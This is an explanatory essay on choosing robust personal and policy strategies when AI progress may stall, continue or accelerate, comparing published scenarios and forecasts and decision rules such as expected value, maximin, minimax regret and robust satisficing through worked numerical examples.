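# Choosing strategies that hold up whether AI progress stalls, continues or accelerates

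## What could happen to AI progress, and how uncertain is it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that otherwise requires human thought, such as drafting a contract or finding a bug in a program. The most capable systems of the 2020s are large language models, which learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and other data. They have improved fast, and most long-term plans now include a guess about whether they will keep improving. A student who picks a five-year degree makes that guess, at least implicitly, and so does a pension fund that buys office buildings. Decision theory (the formal study of choice) deals with how to choose sensibly when nobody can make that guess with confidence, and scenario planning and labour economics also help.

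Most expectations for AI progress fall into three broad capability regimes. In a plateau, the best AI systems stop improving much, though their use may keep spreading. In steady progress, capability keeps growing at about its recent rate. In acceleration, it grows much faster, for instance because AI automates AI research.

Several official bodies divide the possibilities in roughly this way. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD (a policy body of mostly rich countries), described four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) has three trajectories, in which progress slows, continues or takes off, and splits them into five scenarios. In the International AI Safety Report 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026)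 found it plausible that progress to 2030 could slow or plateau, continue, or accelerate dramatically. Their agreement is a little weaker as evidence than it looks, because the three publications were not fully independent. Bengio and his colleagues drew on the OECD's research, the OECD team interviewed Bengio as one of its nine experts, and Hobbs was among the outside experts who advised on or reviewed the UK scenarios.

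### The year 2030 in each regime

Progress stalls most completely in the OECD paper's first scenario, where the best AI systems of mid-2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They finish in minutes some tasks that take a person hours, but they still make things up, lose track during long tasks and need a human to supply context and check the result. Their memory amounts to keeping notes. The low-end UK trajectory is milder, with progress slowing only after 2028. By 2030, AI writes nearly all code and matches a competent human assistant on well-defined tasks, but skilled people remain better at strategy, negotiation and judgement calls.

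A slowdown of the UK kind sits between a plateau and steady progress. For most decisions it can be treated as a plateau, because a worker or firm would face much the same systems for years at a time, but its higher level still matters.

Several things could bring progress to a halt or near it:

- **Power.** Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest training runs would need about 6 gigawatts by 2030 on the present trend. All the data centres in the United States together draw about 20.
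- **Data.** Developers may use up the public stock of human-written text before 2030, though synthetic data and video could fill the gap.
- **Money.** The cost of the computing power (or "compute") behind a leading model rose 2.8-fold a year from 2015 to 2024, and investors will pay that only while returns seem likely.
- **Chips.** In one of the UK scenarios the slowdown comes from a conflict that disrupts supply chains.
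- **Method.** Training on ever more data, or training models to reason step by step, may simply stop yielding much.
- **Policy.** Governments could stop development on purpose, or do it by accident through rules meant for something else.

The last of these, a pause, differs from the rest because it can end as soon as the people who chose it change their minds. Capability could then jump, so a plan that relies on a pause relies on a plateau of unknown length.

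Even steady progress would make AI much more capable by 2030. In the OECD paper's scenario, AI can by then handle many professional tasks that take a person about a month, provided the work is entirely digital, and it needs only general direction and limits. In the UK version, it matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and can automate most of what a remote worker does. It learns from experience to some extent, through stored records and regular retraining, and robots remain uncommon outside industry. This progress would come mainly from continuing current trends. Hobbs and colleagues report estimates that by 2030 developers could carry out training runs 10,000 times larger than the one behind GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Better algorithms would add to the gains, as the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.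 The trend could continue even if one method stopped working. When plain scaling appeared to yield less, developers got further gains by training models to reason.

In the Government Office for Science's acceleration scenario, AI outperforms expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029 and makes decades' worth of scientific discoveries in a few years. Robots improve too, though in the OECD's version they still mostly lag behind people at physical work. Progress accelerates in both scenarios because each generation of AI systems helps build the next, and each cycle takes less time than the one before.

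AI research could be largely automated without progress accelerating. Even in the UK authors' middle trajectory, agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step work on their own) automate a large share of AI research, but progress continues at a steady pace because compute and good data run short and returns diminish. Acceleration depends mainly on whether automated researchers can get round the other bottlenecks, and it is still unclear whether they can. For example, they may need scarce computing power to test their ideas, and the easy ideas may run out.

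Small differences in the pace of AI progress lead to very different outcomes. Hobbs and colleagues measured progress by the length of software task that the best AI system completes half the time, where length is the time the task takes a human expert. The measure comes from METR, a group that tests AI systems. Their starting value was 137 minutes, and the length had been doubling every seven months. Their scenarios differ only in *n*, the number of further doublings by 2030, so the length in that year is 137 × 2ⁿ minutes.

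| OECD scenario | Assumed pace | Doublings by 2030 | Task length in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | one more doubling, then none | 1 | about 4½ hours |
| Slows | each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | about 4.7 | about 58 hours |
| Continues | seven months per doubling | 8 | about 585 hours |
| Accelerates | each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | about 15 | about 90,000 hours |

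The paper gives rounder figures (4 hours, 2 days, 24 days and "more than a month", with a day as 24 hours of work); the more exact figures here follow from its assumptions. The bottom row comes to about 45 years of full-time work, and under the same rule the task length becomes infinite after 70 months, so the row is not a literal forecast. It does show how little we can infer about 2030 from the recent trend, since a 10% change in the pace of each step makes the difference between a task as long as a long project and one as long as a whole career.

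### Capability and adoption

The top row is out of date, which is a different problem. The OECD evidence ends in October 2025. By February 2026, the best systems were completing 12-hour software tasks about half the time, according to METR figures that the Government Office for Science cites. On that measure, a plateau beginning in early 2026 would have started well above the level at which the OECD scenario stalls, though the measure covers a narrow kind of work at a modest success rate.

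The consequences of a stall therefore depend on how capable AI has become by then. If progress stops at the 2025 level, AI remains a tool that needs close supervision. In the UK scenario where progress slows after 2028, AI writes nearly all code by 2030. Hobbs and colleagues also point out that one regime can follow another, such as rapid progress to 2027 and then a plateau. Slow progress could also come first. In the UK's slowest scenario, developers keep looking for new designs, and a breakthrough after years of little change could catch institutions off guard.

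Even if AI capability, meaning what the best systems can do, levelled off at a known point, that alone would not determine what happens to jobs. The effect also depends on adoption, which is how widely people use the systems and how much they let them do unsupervised. Airliners are a rough parallel. According to the OECD, passenger aircraft stopped getting faster around 1960, at about 500 knots, yet air travel went on changing business and tourism for decades. The Government Office for Science reports that in 2026 only about one British firm in four uses AI, and that fewer than a third of employees in those firms use it. Firms could therefore keep reorganising work around existing systems for many years after those systems stopped improving.

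Each UK scenario has separate scores from 1 to 5 for capability, adoption and labour displacement, meaning the extent to which AI replaces workers instead of helping them.

| UK scenario | Capability | Adoption | Displacement | Work in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | 1 | losses mostly in junior and routine roles |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | 3 | significant layoffs in exposed sectors |
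| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | 2 | stable unemployment, rising real wages |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | 4 | recession-era unemployment |
| Take-Off | 5 | 4 | 5 | unemployment above recession levels, with rapid growth |

The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios have the same capability score, and AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks in both. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of compute keep people involved, and most firms use AI to produce more. In Transformation Economy, most firms automate the remote work they can, and only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. Open Frontier has weaker AI than Augmented Growth but more job displacement, so a worker could be worse off under slow progress than under fast progress.

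These scores are assumptions. The combinations were chosen to be coherent and usefully different, so the table is not evidence of which ones are likely. The scores also generally reflect an assumption that better AI would mean wider use, with the caveat that law, culture or restricted access could break that link. The table shows only that informed people checked these combinations for contradictions and kept them.

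The gap widens further over time. In Slow Burn, the scenario where AI disrupts work least, economic growth and displacement both rise in the outlook to 2040 if systems become more reliable and firms overcome the obstacles to using them. In Open Frontier, displacement probably grows through the 2030s. A report in 2029 that AI has "hit a wall" would therefore not mean that occupations had finished changing.

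### How far apart the forecasts are

The scenario writers declined to assign probabilities to any of this. Others have made forecasts, usually by giving a date for some milestone. The philosopher Toby Ord collected many of these and added his own in *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay for Forethought. Each date depends on how the forecaster defines the milestone. Ord forecasts transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if its goals diverged from ours and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a level of capability and doesn't include its effects in the definition. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, forecasts the full automation of remote work. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of systems equivalent to a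 new country full of highly intelligent people.

The Forethought essay also reports forecasts by groups. In 2022 and 2023, Grace and colleagues asked thousands of researchers presenting at the top AI conferences when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, pools its users' estimates of when we will have artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. The pooled estimate spans a very wide range of dates.

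| Forecaster | Milestone | Date and spread |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei (February 2025) | a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | possibly 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | median 2030; 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Ord | transformative AI, as above | median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
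| Erdil | full automation of remote work | median 2045 |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues, 2022 and 2023) | machines better and cheaper than human workers at every task | 80% intervals from years to centuries |

Forecasts differ partly because they define the milestone differently. Kokotajlo's is a capability, while Ord's includes an effect on the world. Forecasts of capability will tend to be earlier, since even very capable systems have to be adopted in laboratories and offices before they can double the rate of any activity. But differing definitions can't explain why one person's estimate spans a wide range of dates. Kokotajlo is among the best-known proponents of early dates. His most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that his milestone will have arrived by then. His estimate puts 28% on the current US presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after and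 24% on everything later. Ord remarks that a policymaker who really understood this would hear "no idea", which he says undersells the forecast but summarizes it better than "four years".

The estimates also change over time. The average Metaculus forecast of the time left until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. The surveyed researchers' timelines shortened by about 30% between 2022 and 2023. Since 2023, Kokotajlo's forecast has moved later and Erdil's has moved earlier. These changes are a reason not to base a plan on anyone's current median.

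In the Forethought essay, Ord concludes that nearly everyone should hold a broad distribution, because too many well-informed people disagree for anyone to be confident that their own camp is right. Experts are not equally good, and someone with strong reasons to trust a particular model may be right to follow it, but that gives little support to a narrow forecast when the individual forecasters are themselves this unsure.

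### Why this is deep uncertainty

An insurer faces ordinary risk because it has good figures for how many houses will burn down, even though it does not know which ones. Under deep uncertainty, people cannot agree on the probabilities or on how actions lead to outcomes. The Government Office for Science uses the term in a stronger sense, for cases where even the range of possibilities is unknown, and says that more data or calculation will not resolve the uncertainty.

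AI progress meets both parts of the first definition. The experts whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted differed greatly on the probabilities. They mostly expected something between slower and continued progress by 2030, but all of them thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. The history of AI does not include enough similar cases to estimate the probabilities from past frequencies. The link from actions to outcomes is also uncertain. The UK scenarios include two quite different job markets at the same level of AI capability, so an accountant with a perfect forecast of the technology would still not know whether to retrain.

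One could average the probabilities that Ord, Kokotajlo and others state and plan from the result, and Ord himself says one could do a lot worse than blend three leading forecasts. But this requires choosing weights, matching up milestones that don't mean the same thing, and converting dates into regimes, and reasonable people will do each of these differently. The resulting numbers are still good grounds for refusing to treat either very early or very late arrival as negligible, but they are poor grounds for a choice that would reverse if they shifted a little.

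Whether a choice would reverse depends on its payoffs. A payoff is how good the result of a choice is in a given regime, judged by the chooser's own standard, such as income, security, free time or lives saved. Each option has a payoff in each regime, but the chooser can pick only the option. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bookkeeper is weighing an expensive two-year course against staying in her job, and scores the results out of ten.

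| | Plateau | Steady progress | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the course | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Stay in the job | 5 | 5 | 4 |

If AI progress plateaus, she has many years to earn back the fees. If it accelerates, her new skill loses its value soon after she qualifies, and her savings are gone. If *p* is the probability of a plateau and *a* is the probability of acceleration, the course beats staying by 3*p* − 3*a* points on average, so it is the better bet exactly when she thinks a plateau is more likely than acceleration. Two bookkeepers with the same tastes and payoffs could make opposite choices, both with correct arithmetic, because they follow different experts on which outcome is more likely.

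The payoffs are uncertain too, because they depend on what employers do as well as on how AI progresses. Her 5 for staying put under steady progress might be a 7 if employers keep people involved, as in Augmented Growth, or a 2 if they automate whatever they can.

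## What makes a choice robust?

The better of the bookkeeper's two options depended on whether she thought a plateau more likely than acceleration. People who can't settle that question often look for another option that turns out reasonably well either way. A robust choice does acceptably well in every regime taken seriously, even if it is best in none. "Acceptably" can be defined precisely in several ways, which can lead the same person to different choices.

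Suppose a mid-career worker has four options and scores the results out of ten. The payoffs and probabilities in this example are invented.

| | Plateau | Steady progress | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long specialised training | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Bet on AI | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Transferable skills plus savings | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| No change | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The long training takes years and prepares her for one profession. Betting on AI means putting most of her time and money into things that gain value as AI improves, such as a job at an AI company that pays partly in shares. The transferable option is to take shorter courses that are useful in many jobs and keep a cash reserve.

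She can rule out "no change". Transferable skills plus savings beat it in every regime (7 to 6, 7 to 4 and 5 to 2), so no view about the future of AI could make it the better choice. One option dominates another when it is at least as good in every regime and better in at least one. Removing dominated options is uncontroversial, but it is only as reliable as the payoffs. Her margin in a plateau is a single point, so if the courses cost more than she expects, "no change" may no longer be dominated.

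Dominance gets her no further, because each of the remaining options beats each of the others in at least one regime.

### Four rules

Write *U*(*x*, *r*) for the payoff of option *x* in regime *r*, and *p*, *s* and *a* for the probabilities of a plateau, steady progress and acceleration. The standard rule in economics is to pick the option with the highest expected value, which is the average payoff weighted by probability:

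EV(*x*) = *p* × *U*(*x*, plateau) + *s* × *U*(*x*, steady progress) + *a* × *U*(*x*, acceleration)

Say she puts the probabilities at 20%, 50% and 30%. The expected value of the AI bet is then 0.2 × 2 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 10 = 6.9. The expected value is 6.4 for transferable skills and 5.0 for the long training.

Other rules do without stated probabilities. McPhail, Maier and colleagues, in *Robustness Metrics*, compared eleven measures that planners use for things like water supply, and traced the main ones to their origins. Maximin goes back to Abraham Wald in 1950. It looks only at each option's worst payoff and picks the option whose worst is least bad:

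choose *x* to maximise min over *r* of *U*(*x*, *r*)

The worst payoffs are 0 for the long training, 2 for the AI bet and 5 for transferable skills, so maximin picks transferable skills.

Leonard Savage's rule of 1951, minimax regret, compares each payoff with what she could have had. Regret is the gap between an option's payoff in a regime and the best payoff available in that regime:

*R*(*x*, *r*) = max over *y* of *U*(*y*, *r*) − *U*(*x*, *r*)

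The rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. The best available payoffs are 10, 7 and 10, which gives these regrets:

| | Plateau | Steady progress | Acceleration | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long specialised training | 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Bet on AI | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Transferable skills plus savings | 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Transferable skills win again. Robust satisficing grew out of Herbert Simon's observation that people often look for an option that meets their requirements and don't insist on the best one. It needs a floor, *f*, below which a result is unacceptable, and it picks the option that clears the floor most widely:

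choose *x* to maximise the share of regimes in which *U*(*x*, *r*) ≥ *f*

With a floor of 5, transferable skills pass in all three regimes and the other two options pass in two.

Three rules favour transferable skills, while expected value favours the AI bet by half a point. The expected value of transferable skills minus that of the AI bet is 5*p* − 5*a*, where *p* is the probability of a plateau and *a* is the probability of acceleration. Steady progress doesn't affect the difference because both options score 7 there. Transferable skills therefore beat the AI bet exactly when a plateau is more likely than acceleration. The long training has the highest expected value only when a plateau is more likely than acceleration by more than 25 percentage points. Someone who accepts these payoffs and wants to maximise expected value therefore needs to estimate only the gap between those two probabilities.

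### Where each rule goes wrong

A choice based on expected value depends on the probability assigned to each scenario, and disagreement about those probabilities is what makes AI progress a case of deep uncertainty. With probabilities of 20% for a plateau, 50% for continued progress and 30% for acceleration, moving six percentage points from acceleration to a plateau reverses the recommendation. Published forecasts vary so widely that it is hard to see how anyone could defend their probabilities to within six points.

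Maximin has the opposite fault, because it ignores probabilities even when they are lopsided. Suppose the worker became 90% sure of acceleration and gave a plateau only a 1% chance. The AI bet would then have an expected value of 9.65, against 5.2 for transferable skills, but maximin would still reject it because its payoff in a plateau is 2. If she then dropped the plateau from her list, a change of only one percentage point, the AI bet's worst payoff would rise to 7 and maximin would select it.

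Another objection, which Puppe and Schlag (2006) describe as central, is that maximin focuses on the state with the lowest payoffs, however low they are. Suppose acceleration goes badly for nearly everyone, so that the three options are worth 0, 1 and 0.5 there. Under maximin, one would now choose the AI bet because it is worth half a point more than the next-best option in that state, despite its five-point deficit in a plateau. Puppe and Schlag showed that when payoffs in some states are always lower than in all others, the classic axioms behind maximin no longer rule out ignoring those bad states. This gives some support to choosing on the basis of the futures where the choice makes a real difference.

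Minimax regret is less pessimistic, but its choice depends on which other options are available. Suppose the worker hears of a fourth option, a start-up funded with borrowed money, with payoffs of 0 in a plateau, 0 under steady progress and 14 under acceleration. No rule described so far would pick it. But it raises the best available payoff under acceleration from 10 to 14, which adds 4 to every other option's regret in that scenario. The largest regrets are now 14 for the long training, 9 for transferable skills, 8 for the AI bet and 10 for the start-up. The rule therefore switches from transferable skills to the AI bet, although the payoffs of both are unchanged.

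Focusing on the largest regret causes this. Averaging regrets would not, because an option's average regret is the average of the best payoffs (8.5 at 20/50/30) minus the option's expected value, so ranking options by average regret gives the same order as ranking them by expected value.

Robust satisficing avoids the menu problem if the floor is fixed, but then everything depends on the floor. The number of regimes in which each option passes changes like this:

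| Floor | Long training | Bet on AI | Transferable skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Transferable skills are the single best choice only when the lowest acceptable score is above 2 and no higher than 5. For someone who needs at least an 8, they are the worst of the three. In the university lecture *Robustness & Deep Uncertainty*, Doss-Gollin (2026) found the same sensitivity in a choice between three dike heights. The middle height won when the minimum acceptable net benefit was $1 million, but all three tied at $4 million. He calls the threshold a value judgement.

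A floor is easier to defend when it reflects a real constraint, such as a levee that must not overflow, a household that has to pay its rent, or a firm that must meet its debts. McPhail and colleagues recommend satisficing measures when the main concern is whether such a constraint is met, as when a city must not run out of water. They think regret is more suitable when the concern is overspending on capacity that turns out not to be needed. The worker's floor of 5 is reasonable if it stands for being able to keep her home, but worthless if she chose it to get the answer she wanted.

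### Robust satisficing under examination

Robust satisficing is popular among people who advise governments on long-term policy, but until recently philosophers had paid it little attention. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) examined the version associated with Robust Decision Making, a planning method from the research organisation RAND. They saw its main appeal as protection against a wrong best guess, since a policy that is optimal on one set of probabilities can be terrible on another that the evidence doesn't exclude.

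The literature on imprecise probabilities compares a person's uncertainty to a committee whose members each hold a different set of probabilities, all compatible with the evidence. The committee could use plurality voting, where each member votes for the option with the highest expected value according to their own probabilities. M. K. Starr proposed a rule of this kind in the 1960s. Robust satisficing corresponds instead to approval voting, where each member votes for every option that is good enough.

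The two methods lead to very different conclusions about the worker's choice. Suppose the committee represents every possible combination of the three probabilities equally, and "good enough" means an expected value of at least 5.

| | Members who rank it best | Members who find it good enough |
|---|---|---|
| Long specialised training | 28% | 58% |
| Bet on AI | 50% | 78% |
| Transferable skills plus savings | 22% | 100% |

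Transferable skills come last in the plurality vote and win the approval vote unanimously.

Mogensen and Thorstad argue for approval voting on the grounds that plurality voting suffers from split votes. Suppose the worker realises there are two ways to bet on AI, the original and a bolder one worth 0.7, 6.7 and 10.7. The members who favoured the AI bet now divide, about a quarter of the committee for each version, and the long training wins with its 28%, even though it is no better than before. Under approval voting, every member still approves of transferable skills. Any plan can be subdivided into variants more or less at will, so a rule whose result depends on the subdivision is a poor guide.

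This argument supports a fixed floor, but RAND's analysts usually define a satisfactory result as one with small regret, because decision-makers want choices that won't look foolish afterwards beside the alternatives. A standard based on regret depends on which options are compared, so adding the start-up that nobody wants could again turn a winner into a loser. Mogensen and Thorstad think avoiding such reversals matters much more than avoiding embarrassment. They add that a catastrophe is bad by an absolute standard. If no available policy could have prevented a runaway greenhouse effect, every policy's regret would be zero, but it would still be a catastrophe. On a smaller scale, a worker losing her home would also be bad even if no policy could have prevented it.

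A harder problem is that robust satisficing may rely on the probabilities it is meant to do without. The committee's vote shares depended on assuming that every combination of probabilities was equally represented. That assumption looks like a set of probabilities about probabilities, and Savage argued that anyone who has those can average them into a single set, which reduces the method to ordinary expected value.

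Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reason not to treat a measure of how many committee members agree as a probability. It is a probability only if exactly one member is right, and some philosophers hold that when evidence is vague, the correct state of mind is also vague, so no single member is right. Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure how many people this will persuade, and it fits poorly with the habit among RAND's analysts of calling the probabilities "unknown", as if there were a correct set to find. The argument also fails when the measure counts regimes instead of committee members, because exactly one regime will happen.

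The worker can see this at a floor of 6, where all three options pass in two regimes out of three. If she splits acceleration into one regime with capable robots and one without, and the payoffs are the same in both, the AI bet passes in three regimes out of four and the others still pass in two. The AI bet now comes out ahead, although she has learned nothing new. Doss-Gollin similarly describes a dike that meets its standard in 70% of sea-level scenarios when the analyst samples them evenly and in 90% when the samples cluster around moderate rises.

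At a floor of 5, transferable skills pass in every regime, so they score 100% however the worker weights or subdivides the three regimes. The hidden probabilities affect the result only when no option clears the floor in every regime, or when someone adds a regime with new payoffs. She therefore has a reason to prefer an option that passes in every regime to one that merely passes in more regimes than its rivals.

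We also can't appeal to a record of success. RAND's analysts developed the method for decisions that play out over decades, and Mogensen and Thorstad point out that we can't yet observe how those decisions turned out. They add that even if approval voting beats plurality voting, some other method that needs no floor might beat both. They regard this as the strongest obstacle to justifying robust satisficing.

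### The case for estimating probabilities anyway

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief to be revised as evidence comes in, reply that people should put numbers on their uncertainty, however rough, and maximise expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad quote the philosopher John Broome, whose advice on climate policy is to "do your best with probabilities and values". Cooke (2014), in *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, complains that people often invoke deep uncertainty to avoid quantifying it. Writers trace the idea to the economist Frank Knight, but according to Cooke, Knight meant subjective probability and envisioned a scientific way of quantifying it.

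A Bayesian can also explain much of the appeal of cautious rules without giving up expected value. Suppose the scores in the worker's table stood for income, and each doubling of income did her the same amount of good. She should then average the logarithms of the scores, and with probabilities of 20/50/30, transferable skills come out slightly ahead of the AI bet (1.84 to 1.80). This puts her caution in the payoffs, where it belongs. But if the scores already measure how good each result is by her own standard, they include her dislike of risk, and adding a cautious rule counts it twice. I think this is the best Bayesian argument, and it means that anyone who prefers maximin or a floor should first check what their payoffs measure.

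The counter-reply is that a table with three regimes and nine payoffs is a crude sketch of the future, and picking the option with the highest estimate tends to favour options whose value has been overestimated. Suppose three options are all truly worth 6, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. In seven cases out of eight, at least one option will look like a 7, and the maximiser will choose it but get only a 6. Statisticians call the broader problem overfitting, where a procedure tuned closely to limited information does worse on new cases than a simpler one. The worker's AI bet is vulnerable to this problem because its whole lead over transferable skills disappears if its payoff under steady progress is really 6 and not 7. *Embedding some benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty* adds that an analysis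 which presents deep uncertainty as well understood may make decision-makers overconfident and lead them to strategies that fail when events take another course.

This is a good reason to distrust a lead of half a point, but it doesn't show that robust satisficing is more reliable. Transferable skills score exactly 5 under acceleration, so if that estimate is even slightly too high, they miss the floor and all three options tie. Maximin and minimax regret tolerate a larger error here, because transferable skills would keep their lead under both rules until their payoff under acceleration fell from 5 to 2. A Bayesian can also allow for errors by lowering estimates that look too good. How people with limited time and rough numbers should decide is still disputed, and no experiment has settled it for choices like these.

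James Doss-Gollin and Klaus Keller proposed something between the two positions in *A Subjective Bayesian Framework for Synthesizing Deep Uncertainties in Climate Risk Management* (2023). The analyst states several sets of probabilities openly, works out the expected results under each, and calls an option robust only if it holds up under all of them. For the worker, the expected values under three invented forecasts (plateau, steady progress, acceleration) would be:

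| | 50/40/10 | 20/50/30 | 10/40/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long specialised training | 7.4 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Bet on AI | 4.8 | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| Transferable skills plus savings | 6.8 | 6.4 | 6.0 |

Transferable skills are not the best option under any of these forecasts, but they never fall more than 2 points behind the best one. The AI bet falls behind by up to 2.6 points and the long training by up to 4.6. These results depend on which forecasts someone chooses to include. Without the first column, the AI bet would be best under both remaining forecasts. The advantage of the method is that critics can see that column and argue about whether to include it.

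### When the rules agree

McPhail and colleagues point out that if one option beats another in every scenario, every measure ranks them in the same order. Measures disagree when one option is better in some scenarios and worse in others, and the measures weight those scenarios differently. This happens with Doss-Gollin's dikes, for which six measures produced three different winners. *How robust is a robust policy?*, a study of European energy policy that compared five measures, recommends using several of them for this reason.

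The four rules can agree even when the best option depends on the scenario. All four favor transferable skills, whose worst payoff is 5, whenever a plateau is less than 25 percentage points likelier than acceleration. A worker who believes the gap is that small doesn't need to choose between the rules.

If she thinks acceleration is more likely than a stall, expected value favors the AI bet, unlike the other rules, but she can calculate how much she would give up by choosing transferable skills instead. The average loss is 5 × (*a* − *p*) points, where *a* is the probability of acceleration and *p* is the probability of a stall. In return, she gets 7 points instead of 2 if progress stalls. The average loss is half a point at 20/50/30 and 2 points at 10/40/50. Many people would accept losing half a point but hesitate to lose 2, and they can decide without first agreeing on a general theory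 of choice.

She may also be able to do better by combining options. Suppose she can put a fifth of her time and money into the AI bet and the rest into transferable skills, and that the payoffs mix in proportion. The mixture is worth 6 in a plateau, 7 under steady progress and 6 under acceleration. Compared with transferable skills alone, its worst payoff rises from 5 to 6, a point above the floor, and its largest regret falls from 5 to 4. Its expected value at 20/50/30 rises from 6.4 to 6.5. The full AI bet still has a higher expected value, at 6.9, but the mixture ranks at least as high as transferable skills alone under every rule. Money is easy to split this way, but a degree often isn't, since half a qualification may be worth much less than half as much as a whole one.

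## Which future should count most in a decision?

Expected value weights each regime by its probability alone. That is enough when the payoffs already measure everything the chooser cares about, as the mid-career worker's did. People who want to help others usually start with a measure that is less complete. A civil servant who hopes to make AI safer, for example, can estimate how much useful work she would do in each regime, but she also has to ask how much that work would achieve there. Leverage is how much difference one unit of effort or money makes in a given regime, and it can vary so much between regimes that the most likely one should not count most.

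The value of an option *x* is then a sum over the regimes *r*:

*V*(*x*) = sum over *r* of *P*(*r*) × *L*(*r*) × *E*(*x*, *r*)

Here *P* is the probability of the regime, *L* is the leverage in it, and *E* is the option's effect, the number of units of useful effort it delivers there.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plateau has a probability of 20% and a leverage of 1, steady progress has a probability of 50% and a leverage of 3, and acceleration has a probability of 30% and a leverage of 10. A newcomer and a senior official both want to reduce the dangers of AI, and each can either help now or train first. Effects are measured on a scale where each person's present capacity is 1.

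| | Plateau | Steady progress | Acceleration | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help now (either person) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.7 |
| Train first (newcomer) | 6 | 3 | 0 | 5.7 |
| Train first (senior official) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.55 |

Helping now is worth 0.2 × 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 × 1 = 4.7, and 3.0 of that comes from acceleration. So although acceleration has only a 30% chance, it accounts for 64% of the value, twice as much as the most likely regime.

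Training would be useless to the newcomer under acceleration, but she should still train because it would make her three times as effective under steady progress and six times as effective in a plateau. The official has less left to learn, so he should help now. If leverage were left out of the calculation, training would be slightly better than helping now for him too, by 1.05 to 1.

His choice is fairly secure, since about 19 percentage points of probability would have to move from acceleration to steady progress before training matched it. Hers would reverse if just over six points moved from steady progress to acceleration, or if leverage under acceleration were 14 instead of 10. So the leverage figures need as much scrutiny as the probabilities.

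### Why effort might achieve more in one future

The usual reason for giving early AI extra weight is that preparation for it is neglected. Cotton-Barratt (2015) modelled this in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, comparing safety work aimed at AI arriving within twenty years with work aimed at AI arriving in the fifty years after that. He assumed that nobody knows how hard the problem is, so the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total effort. Going from 10 researchers to 20 then helps as much as going from 100 to 200, and one extra researcher adds an amount proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is all the effort the problem will receive before the deadline. Because *x* is smaller when the deadline is early, each extra researcher adds more.

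Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied guesses for the model. Their median guesses were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival, and that the late problem would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so extra work on the early scenario came out about three times as valuable, even though that scenario was less likely. But guesses for the ratio of total work ranged from 1.4 to 30, and at 1.4 work on the late scenario is about twice as valuable. Late-scenario work is also more valuable, by three to two, in a second model where work done now attracts more work later. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models. His probabilities are out of date, since "soon" meant before about 2035 and some well-known forecasters now give median dates well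 before then.

Oscar Delaney's *What timelines to act on* lists considerations on both sides for people working on AI safety. Besides neglect, he cites predictability, because if powerful AI comes soon, we can make a decent guess at how developers will build it and what would help. He adds that if catastrophe is fairly unlikely overall, much of the remaining danger probably comes from powerful AI arriving unusually early. It is also easier to switch from urgent work to slower plans than the reverse, though this is more about timing than leverage.

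On the other side, many people in the field are junior and will have more influence later. Some work, such as certain international agreements, has to happen in sequence, and other work, such as building a movement, pays off only after years of growth. People who think the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen to arguments for AI safety rules may also do better to prepare for a later government. Delaney reports the view that the very best futures are easier to reach when society has longer to prepare, though he notes that more time makes an autocracy more likely to lead AI development.

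Another of his considerations in favor of focusing on late arrival is "playing to your outs", an idea from card games. A player who is losing should assume that the cards that could still save her will come. Someone who thinks early AI almost certainly ends in disaster might likewise concentrate on late arrival, where disaster might still be avoided. This approach and concentrating on the most dangerous scenario both follow from the same S-shaped curve, though they seem opposed. If *q* is the chance of avoiding catastrophe and it follows a logistic curve as effort increases, an extra unit of effort raises *q* by an amount proportional to *q* × (1 − *q*). That increase is largest when *q* is 50% and almost nothing near 0% or 100%.

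Two people who agree that early AI is more dangerous should sometimes still work on different futures. In an invented example, an optimist puts the chance of avoiding catastrophe at 70% if AI comes early and 95% if it comes late, so her effort does over four times as much good in the early case (0.21 against 0.05). A pessimist puts the chances at 5% and 50%, so his effort does about five times as much good in the late case (0.25 against 0.05).

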